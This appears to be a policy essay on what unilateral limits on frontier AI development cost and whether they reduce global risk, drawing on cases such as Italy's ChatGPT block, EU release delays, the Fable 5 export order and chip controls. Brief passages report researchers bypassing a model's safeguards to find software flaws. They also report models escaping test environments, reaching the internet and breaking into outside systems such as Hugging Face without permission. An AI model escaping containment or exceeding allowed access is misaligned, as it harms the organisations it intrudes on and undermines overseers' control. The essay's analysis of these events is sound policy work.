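Suppose the stop has ended and the restricted developers are nine months behind. Both sides now improve along the same path, and their pace doubles every year because AI is helping with the research. The restricted developers stay nine months behind, but the gap in capability keeps widening. When the rival is working at twice the old pace, its lead equals 14 months of progress at the old pace. A year later, it equals 28 months.

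The stop still has a level effect when measured in time, but it has a growth effect when measured in what the models can do. The second measure matters more because customers pay for capability and armies could use it.

The delay could also grow or shrink. A rival with better models might attract more customers, spend the revenue on computing, and pull further ahead. Once the restricted developers restart, they might use the rival's models in their own research, which would help them catch up. But they could use only the models the rival had released, and the rival would have good reason to keep its best research tools to itself.

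This feedback also affects which limits make a country lose the most. If a government delays the sale of a new model but lets its developer use it internally, the model can still help build the next one. If the government also forbids internal use, research slows down, even though customers may notice no difference. The stricter rule could be worthwhile for a country that worries mainly about AI improving itself too fast, but the country would lose far more than one would estimate from the release date alone.

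### The race model

If a small lead can grow into a large one, developers have a strong reason to cut corners to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this incentive.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

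A safe win is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 they think a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes its own victory more dangerous. When the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the safety level is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. That chance rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half as much enmity.

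When everyone can see everyone's capability, the level of safety the leader chooses depends on its lead. If it is ahead of the next team by Δ, it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team far ahead can take every precaution and still win, while a team barely ahead takes almost none. Similarly, in the delay calculation, a leader can accept a restriction and stay ahead if the restriction delays it by less than its lead.

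Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions allow a rough estimate of the risk when the leader commits to complete safety whatever its rivals do, a case they did not consider. In an ordinary race between two teams with full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader is bound to complete safety, the other team can win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. With a lead of 0.8, binding the leader instead raises the risk from 20% to about 80%, because the unrestricted leader would have been fairly safe, and the restriction lets the weaker team win by abandoning most of its precautions.

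In both cases the restricted team loses the race. With full enmity it gets nothing even if its rival succeeds safely. The appeal of a unilateral restriction in this model therefore depends on both the danger and how much a country minds being second.

The race model's most important assumption is that the first team to build powerful AI settles the outcome for everyone. A pork exporter that falls behind one year, by contrast, can recover the next. AI has so far looked more like the pork trade, since leads have lasted only months. The race model becomes more realistic if AI research accelerates enough for a short lead to become permanent.

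Two other assumptions probably make unilateral safety look too costly. Every precaution slows a team down, and no team learns anything from another.

### Whether rivals would keep their pace

Followers learn a great deal from leaders by seeing which approaches work and by training their own models on a leader's answers, a practice called distillation. If they depend heavily on what they learn this way, they would slow down once the leader stopped, and the nine-month deficit would shrink.

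The table shows how much difference this makes when a leader with a three-month lead stops for one year. The gap is in months of progress at the old pace.

| Rival's pace during the stop | Position of the restricted developers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Twice the old pace | 21 months behind |
| Unchanged | 9 months behind |
| Half the old pace | 3 months behind |
| A quarter of the old pace | Level |

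Events in China in 2026 offer a partial test. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on Chinese AI, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers then released no major new flagship model for about two months. Some observers concluded that the Chinese companies had depended on copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which improved on its predecessor despite the new defences. Moonshot had credited the predecessor's gains to its own design work.

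This is good evidence that Chinese developers do more than copy. But Moonshot may have collected useful data before the defences tightened, and American companies kept releasing models that showed what was possible. 佘 also acknowledges that Chinese developers have less money and computing power, which would make it harder for them to set the pace alone.

The historical lags don't show whether followers depend on a leader. Raschka finds that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. A lag that stays within a few months could mean that followers are copying, or that they work independently at about the same speed. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, found that by December 2024 the open model DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5. But DeepSeek also had a leader to follow, and no leading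 country has stopped for long enough to show what followers would do without one.

Who stops also matters. If all the leading American companies stopped, Chinese developers would have nobody ahead of them to copy. If only the EU stopped, Chinese developers could keep learning from the Americans, so there would be little reason to expect them to slow down.

### Cheaper models and safer products

A developer that falls behind may still keep some customers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charged half as much for its model as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that scored higher on one widely used index at the time. A Mozilla study covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also found Chinese open-weight models drastically cheaper to use. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still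 pay for the most capable model, but an open model that is good enough for the task can save them a lot of money.

This is limited comfort for a developer held back by the law. Second-rank models sell because they are cheap, and a company that built its business on having the best model may not be able to match their prices. After a year's stop, it could be competing with open-weight models that are better than its own and anyone can run. Even if it kept its customers, it might lose most of its profit.

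Companies may recover some of what they spend on safety. Abiri reports that companies say well-designed governance rules streamline their development, and cites the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued that good environmental regulation can prompt innovations that offset part of the cost of complying, or even more than offset it. Danish pig farmers did something similar on a small scale when they improved hygiene and changed how they fed piglets.

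The argument is plausible for disclosure and testing, since customers value reliable models and testing finds faults. It is weaker for a cap or a full stop, which prevent developers from building something they could have sold. But under a stop on more capable models, developers could still make existing ones cheaper and more reliable, so their revenue could grow for a while.

### Whether developers could leave

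A restriction costs a country more if the industry can move away. Danish pig farmers could not easily move, because they had land, barns and a share in the slaughterhouses. Much of the fattening and slaughter later moved abroad, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with antibiotics.

An AI company has fewer ties to a place than a livestock farm. Its owner can copy a trained model's files abroad unless the government forbids it, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they move. The company can also sell to customers in countries where it has no staff. Companies have used this mobility to pressure governments. Abiri cites a 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if regulation there proved too strict. OpenAI still operates there. The threat concerned sales in Europe, and because most of the company's research was in the United States, withdrawing would have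 hurt European users more than it would have moved development elsewhere.

Computing is much harder to move. A large data centre takes years to build and needs a lot of electricity. A company can rent computing abroad, but only if someone has enough to spare. Cotra assumes that researchers and experimental computing matter equally. On that assumption, a company that moved all its staff but could get only a quarter of its former computing would find better methods half as fast. It would also have less computing for training.

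A country with much of the world's AI computing could therefore restrict its developers without most of them leaving quickly. Talented researchers in a country with few data centres could leave more easily, because they probably already rent their computing from abroad.

Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models, so a government could watch each of them closely, much as Denmark's two slaughterhouse companies made it easier to enforce the farmers' agreement. But if one of those four left, it would take a large part of the industry with it, whereas losing any single pig farm would hardly have affected Denmark's.

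## What limits on AI have cost so far

Governments and companies have limited AI in several ways, and the effects of a few of these limits can be measured. Most restricted who could use a model or when a company could sell it. The closest thing to a halt in frontier training was an 11-day pause at OpenAI in 2026.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the block began suddenly and covered only one country, economists could compare Italians with their neighbours, a kind of comparison nobody could make for Danish pig farms.

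Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half over the first two working days. The next three working days showed no significant difference.

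The 50% fall was from a low base, since only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day before the block. Broader measures of their work did not change significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

The two economists replaced this paper a year later with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the block. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but Italian programmers became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or task) on a given day.

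Less experienced programmers briefly did better without ChatGPT. For two days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong in 2023. In a test that Kreitmeir and Raschky cite, 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect, and people missed the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also just have distracted them.

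Over a longer period, the block seems to have done more harm. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over the eight weeks before the block, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, programmers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more.

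Four days may be too short to detect such effects, since software projects take weeks. But a longer comparison picks up more unrelated differences between countries. Italy, unlike France, has a public holiday on 25 April, and one day off is 5% of a four-week working period. The 6.4% figure is plausible but imprecise.

Neither study shows the effect of losing AI altogether. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, and many people looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week, about 9% more people used a hard-to-block route into Tor, an anonymous network. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound. Bonabi and colleagues, however, concluded that VPNs and rival tools made little difference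 to their own estimates.

If Bonabi and colleagues are right, Italian programmers lost several times as much output as Danish pig farmers, but only for a month. A similar block today would probably reduce output more, because programmers now give AI agents whole tasks. The block doesn't show what restricting development would cost, since it did not stop OpenAI from training models in the United States.

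### Models that reached Europe late

Companies have more often chosen to hold products back from Europe because they were unsure whether they could sell them legally. The research organisation GovAI compared releases in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. Euronews (2026) reports that companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld at least 11% of their model releases in the EU, and 7% in the United Kingdom. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases GovAI identified.

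The web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived in the EU 71 days late. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram arrived there 18 months after their American launch, and that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe.

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, was not directly responsible for these examples. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 4 both came out before the Act's duties on such models applied, though companies may have been preparing for them. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for delaying its AI features. GovAI found that data protection law was a major obstacle. This helps explain the British delays, because the United Kingdom has no AI Act but kept most of the EU's data protection rules when it left the EU.

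In the first five months of 2026, companies no longer delayed or withheld any publicly released model in the EU or UK, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. GovAI suggests this was because companies had built up their legal departments and regulators had made the data protection rules clearer. Danish farmers had a similar experience, with the biggest losses in the first year and a partial recovery as they adapted.

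A rough calculation suggests that the average delay was short even before then. If 11% of releases arrived 71 days late and the rest on time, the average release reached Europeans about eight days late. This average leaves out models that never arrived, so it doesn't reflect the harm to companies that needed one of them.

Smaller firms report a different kind of loss. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation, while 60% had not. The figures appear to come from surveys of more than 1,000 small firms, commissioned by The App Association, an industry group critical of the EU's approach. They also count every removed feature as a loss, even if the law was meant to stop it because it handled personal data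 badly.

### Duties in the EU and American states

The AI Act's duties on developers of the most advanced models have applied since 2 August 2025. As the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce the serious risks it poses.

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It plans to hold discussions with developers before using these powers.

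The EU has since relaxed other parts of the Act. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026 as the law's first formal amendments (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates (National Law Review).

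The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledges that the burden of compliance had been "heavier than expected" and attributes this to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national supervisors. Most of that burden would have fallen on companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes, not on frontier developers. Because the EU has postponed the rules on those uses, nobody will know their full cost for some time.

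No one has published an estimate of what the duties on advanced models cost. Most of the relevant developers have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, so they presumably consider the cost bearable. But the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for only four months, and they could cost a developer much more if it had to withdraw a model.

Graylin and Rosenwasser generally favour regulation, but they cite Europe's lack of frontier companies as a warning against too much of it. They also note that European firms have less access to venture capital. The AI Act cannot be the original cause of Europe's lag, because American developers were well ahead before its requirements took effect. Older European laws may have contributed.

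California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York has passed a similar one. Both require developers to disclose their safety practices, and California's also requires them to report incidents. Graylin and Rosenwasser say New York's takes effect in 2027, while Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, writes that both laws took effect in 2026.

Graylin and Rosenwasser list the state rules in some detail and mention no developer that left because of them, though opponents of such laws often warn that companies will leave. METR estimated that in October 2026, ten months after California's law took effect, San Francisco-based Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a severe slowdown, but it would not reveal a slowdown of 1%.

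### China's review before release

China's security assessments make its rules stricter than California's, and the regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist companies that break them.

Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed close to the frontier, about three months behind by Raschka's calculation. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026.

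The OpenRouter figure exaggerates their commercial success. It measures how much text models process, not what customers pay, so cheap models get a larger share than they would by revenue. It also leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

A country can evidently review models before release and still have strong developers, but nobody has published figures on how much the review slows them down. Any loss is probably a fixed delay that doesn't grow over time, since a company can train its next model while it waits for approval.

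Chinese developers had some protection at home as well. As Kreitmeir and Raschky note, ChatGPT was not available in China, so a Chinese company waiting for approval was not losing customers to it. Tariffs gave European pig farmers a similar advantage. A country that held back its own models while letting in foreign ones without review would leave its developers in a weaker position.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

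In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict a commercial AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It had also given a few partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for work on computer security.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would switch both models off for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check nationality at such short notice. Its older models stayed available.

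Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. It later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem, because less capable models, including one from Moonshot, could find the same flaws.

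Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting the order as unnecessary. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, mentions two other explanations for it. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. The other is that the order was part of a longer dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models (Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*).

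On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Fortune, 2026), and customers regained access the next day.

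Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost. Customers could switch back to its older models, and they had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. An order issued a year after the release would have disrupted far more work.

Unlike the lost sales, some of the burdens on Anthropic have continued since the order ended. The company added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It might have accepted some of these burdens without the order.

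The order may also have slowed Anthropic's research, because it applied to foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading AI companies were born abroad, but many of them will have become American citizens, so the order covered a smaller share. Any slowdown was probably brief, given the pace METR estimated in October.

The greatest loss may be foreign customers' trust. The day after the American order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone in any country could use it. A Japanese developer, Sakana, promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe both as responses to the order. Z.ai must have trained its model before the order, which then gave the company an argument for selling it.

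Froman expects more countries to choose domestic or Chinese models, even if they are somewhat worse, because the United States has shown that it can cut off access. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to Europeans' use of frontier AI than European regulation is. Both claims are reasonable, but nobody has measured how many customers have switched.

Denmark's ban had no comparable effect on trade because foreign buyers could still get Danish pork. Danish farmers also had time to prepare, whereas Anthropic had to comply immediately. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have found a way to verify nationality and kept the model available to Americans. Much of the loss therefore came from how suddenly the government acted.

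Anthropic's statement supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. That same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed mandatory testing before release, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Like the Danish farmers' consent, Anthropic's support suggests that such limits are bearable, though a developer may also support a rule because it hopes the rule will be harder on its competitors.

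### A pause at OpenAI and a filter at Moonshot

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the pause and the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

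OpenAI has not published how much it lost from the pause. If its research stopped completely for those 11 days, it would have lost about an eighth of a three-month lead. The loss was probably smaller, because staff could presumably continue with other work. OpenAI could also keep selling its existing models, so customers had little reason to notice the pause. The ban on live internet access could lead to larger losses over time if it makes some kinds of training harder.

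OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause of some of its training that August. Both pauses were short and voluntary, and the company could end them when it was satisfied. A government-imposed stop would be harder to plan around, especially if it had no fixed end date.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model still led the open-weight models in a general ranking.

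The commercial cost therefore looks small, but it could be larger, because the general ranking doesn't show how well the same model would have done with the missing material. Skill at finding security flaws is also useful to programmers who want to fix them.

The safety benefit looks small too. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33% on the same test, so the new one was much better at hacking despite the filter. It may have learned much of this from ordinary programming material, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at programming. A limit that cut the score back to 33% might have hurt Moonshot far more.

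### Scarce chips in China

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which leaves Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise buy. Although a rival imposed these controls, they offer some evidence of how far a cap on computing might set developers back.

China's shortage of computing power is severe. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

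Raschka estimates a gap of three months between the best open-weight and proprietary models, which is surprisingly small by comparison. If model quality depended only on computing power, Chinese developers should be much further behind. But comparing two sites can mislead, because a developer can use several data centres or rent computing power abroad. Chinese developers have also found cheaper training methods, and they can learn from what American companies release.

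The gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, so Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that the controls failed. They think the controls may even have backfired by pushing China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. But the controls may still have slowed Chinese developers, who might have caught up completely or moved ahead with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

The effect also depends on whether the shortage gets worse. If Chinese developers always had the same fraction of American computing power, they might stay a fixed number of months behind. If a country capped its own developers' computing power, their fraction of what foreign developers had would shrink, because the cap would stay fixed while foreign data centres grew.

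China's record suggests that limited computing power need not be ruinous for a country that is already behind in AI. That is less reassuring for a leading country, which has no foreign models more advanced than its own to learn from.

### How these costs compare with Denmark's

The Danish ban raised the cost of producing a pig by about 1%. Most of the AI cases have no comparable figure, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence above.

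| Limit | Duration | Evidence of cost | Compared with the Danish 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | Four weeks | No clear loss of output in the first days; 6.4% less coding over the month | Probably larger, but temporary |
| Late releases in Europe | Varied; none in early 2026 | At least 11% of releases late or missing | Small on average, large for some users |
| EU and Californian duties on developers | Since August 2025 and January 2026 | No published estimate | Probably similar or smaller |
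| China's review before release | Since 2023 | No published estimate; developers remain strong | Possibly similar |
| US order on Fable 5 | 18 days | No revenue figure; some loss of trust abroad | Probably larger for the models concerned |
| OpenAI's pause | 11 days | At most 11 days of progress | Small and one-time |
| Moonshot's filter | Lasting, for one model | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Small outside hacking |
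| US chip controls | More than three years | Severe shortage of computing; models a few months behind | Much larger |

Except for OpenAI's brief pause, the limits that seem to have cost little all let developers keep building better models. None of the cases directly tests the most expensive proposal, a long halt to frontier training. Multiplying the cost of an 11-day pause by 33 would not give the cost of a year-long one, because staff will wait out 11 days, but over a year some would leave for countries where they could continue their work.

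A long stop could also cost investors money. The largest American technology companies will spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, partly because they expect models to keep improving. Companies could still use the data centres to run existing models for more customers, but some of the spending might never pay off if the models stopped improving.

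Koonin, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, doubts that any government could maintain such a limit. He argues that those who lost out would include doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers, and would be too numerous and vocal to resist. In Denmark, by contrast, most of the cost fell on a single group of producers, who had agreed to it.

Opposition might be slow to build, though, since people would lose little until foreign models overtook the ones they already used.

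## Whether one jurisdiction's limit reduces AI danger beyond its borders

Denmark could reduce antibiotic resistance in its own pigs because bacteria become resistant on the farms that use the drugs. Some harms from AI are also local. If a hospital relies on a faulty diagnostic system or an employer on a biased hiring tool, the people affected usually live nearby. Their government can protect them by regulating the hospital or the employer, even if the developer built the model abroad.

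Other harms cross borders. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

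These incidents happened during testing, so a rule about which models a company may sell would have done little to prevent them. The country where the developer works can require safer testing. A country without frontier developers can make its computer systems more secure, but stopping its own AI research would not protect them from models developed abroad.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) divides the risks of AI into accidents, misuse and structural risks. Structural risks come from changed incentives, as when developers cut back on safety to keep up with rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues think national standards are a promising way to govern how people use AI, but less promising when developers in different countries are racing to build it.

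### How much of the danger one country controls

A simple formula gives a first estimate of what a complete stop in one jurisdiction would achieve:

cut in global risky development = share × (1 − leakage)

Risky development here means work on models capable enough to do serious harm abroad. The share is the fraction of that work done in the jurisdiction before the stop. Leakage is the fraction of the stopped work that developers elsewhere take up because researchers move or rivals expand to serve the customers left behind. Leakage excludes work that rivals would have done anyway.

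Here are two invented jurisdictions.

| | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risky development | 60% | 5% |
| Leakage | 25% | 60% |
| Cut in global risky development | 45% | 2% |

More of the small country's AI work moves abroad because it has few data centres to keep researchers from leaving. Halting development there barely changes the worldwide total, though its own developers bear the full burden.

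The formula holds only if all development is equally dangerous. Suppose the work that moves abroad becomes twice as dangerous because the new developers take fewer precautions. Stopping development in the small country would then reduce the danger by 5% × (1 − 2 × 60%), or −1%, which means the danger would rise by 1%. The large jurisdiction would still cut the danger by 30%.

Leakage could also be negative if rivals learn so much from the leader that they slow down when it stops. With leakage of −25%, risky development would fall by 75% if the large jurisdiction stopped.

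A more basic problem is that danger may not be proportional to the amount of development. If one very capable model is enough to cause a disaster, and a rival will build it anyway, a 45% cut may only delay the disaster. The delay could still be valuable if researchers use it to find better ways to control such models. The formula works better for dangers that grow with the number of capable models, such as everyday cyberattacks.

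The formula also leaves out any influence on other countries. If the limit leads the rest of the world to cut its own risky development by a fraction *f*, the total cut grows by (1 − share) × *f*. With *f* at 10%, the total cut rises from 2% to 11.5% for the small country and from 45% to 49% for the large one. A small jurisdiction's effect on global danger therefore depends mostly on whether it can change what others do.

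### The Brussels effect

The EU often changes what foreign companies do by setting conditions for selling in its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can spread its rules around the world without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. A company that has to meet a strict standard in Europe may find it cheaper to meet the same standard everywhere. Foreign governments may then copy the rule, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for it.

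In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions for this to happen:

1. The jurisdiction has a consumer market that companies cannot afford to leave.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
3. It is willing to set stricter rules than other jurisdictions.
4. The rules concern something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can leave.
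5. Companies cannot easily or cheaply treat each market differently.

She says the last condition best explains which rules spread. Meat largely doesn't meet it, because an exporter can raise some animals for Europe and others for everyone else.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied a similar analysis to the draft AI Act. They expected it to change some products sold outside Europe, especially "high-risk" systems from large American companies. If a rule affects an early design choice, a developer that wants a separate European version has to maintain both from then on. They also thought developers of general-purpose models might build in some EU requirements so that products based on those models would comply by default.

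They warned that the rules, as drafted, could be costly. The European Commission had estimated that the rules would add at most 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17%.

Those predictions concern rules on how companies test, document and monitor their products. A limit on capability would give companies a much stronger reason to leave. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, and the EU admits only companies that keep all their models worldwide below a certain capability. If offering weaker models cut the developer's sales elsewhere by 30%, complying would cost it 24% of its total revenue, more than the 20% it would lose by leaving the EU.

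If the EU instead limited only the models sold in Europe, the developer could sell an older model there and continue development elsewhere. Either way, the limit would not slow development much. The developer would have more reason to comply with a testing rule that cost it 1% of its revenue, because leaving would cost far more.

### How developers have treated the EU's rules

So far, most leading developers have chosen to comply with the EU's duties and stay in its market. But Meta withheld Llama 4 from Europe, which shows that a developer can treat Europe as a separate market by not selling there.

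Labels on AI-generated content may be an example of the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that EU labelling rules would spread, because removing the labels elsewhere might look dishonest. OpenAI was among the first 180 or so organisations to sign the EU's code on labelling, and has extended its hidden markers to audio, according to 高. But it might have done both without the EU, since the markers also help it deal with fakes in other countries.

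The EU's new enforcement powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose AI model there, wherever it is based. Blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", the lawyer Elisabetta Righini says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office had been very cooperative until 24 August, when it sent developers its first formal requests for information.

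The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their safety incidents, including their number, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These questions cover how American companies test and supervise their models, as well as the products they sell in Europe. If the answers lead to safer testing in California, people outside Europe will benefit too.

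Siegmann and Anderljung's main prediction remains untested because the EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules until December 2027 or later. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, argues that the EU made its 2026 amendments under pressure from the US government and American companies, and that the amendments weaken the EU's position as a global standard-setter. The EU also had its own reasons for delay, including late technical standards.

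American pressure on the EU's digital rules extends beyond AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further changes to those rules, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under its competition rules. Bradford described the Brussels effect as a quiet power that works through markets, without coercion, but it is less reliable when another government can punish the EU for using it.

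CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* reports that the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan have also narrowed their rules for technology companies or backed away from enforcing them. This weakens the case for expecting foreign governments to copy EU law, though the report is mainly about competition in digital markets, not AI safety.

### Inspecting developers

The EU's rule on imported meat relies on checks in the exporting country because a laboratory often cannot tell from the meat whether an animal ate growth promoters. A regulator can learn more from a finished AI model, for example by testing whether it can break into a computer network. But these tests do not show how much computing power the developer used, how safely it trained the model, or what stronger models it has kept for itself. Enforcing a limit on development would require someone to inspect the developer.

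The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun. It can now demand access to a developer's models, so it may get access sooner. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

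Three advocacy groups, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have warned EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside assessors work inside the company. METR's team saw internal data on models, computing and staff when it reviewed Anthropic's pace of progress, which gives an idea of what such assessors can access. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training would need much the same information, which they could not get by testing a finished model.

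But METR was there because Anthropic had agreed to it. Anthropic's redactions also meant that foreign governments had to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence for them. They might accept that for a research report, but probably not for a treaty on which their security depended.

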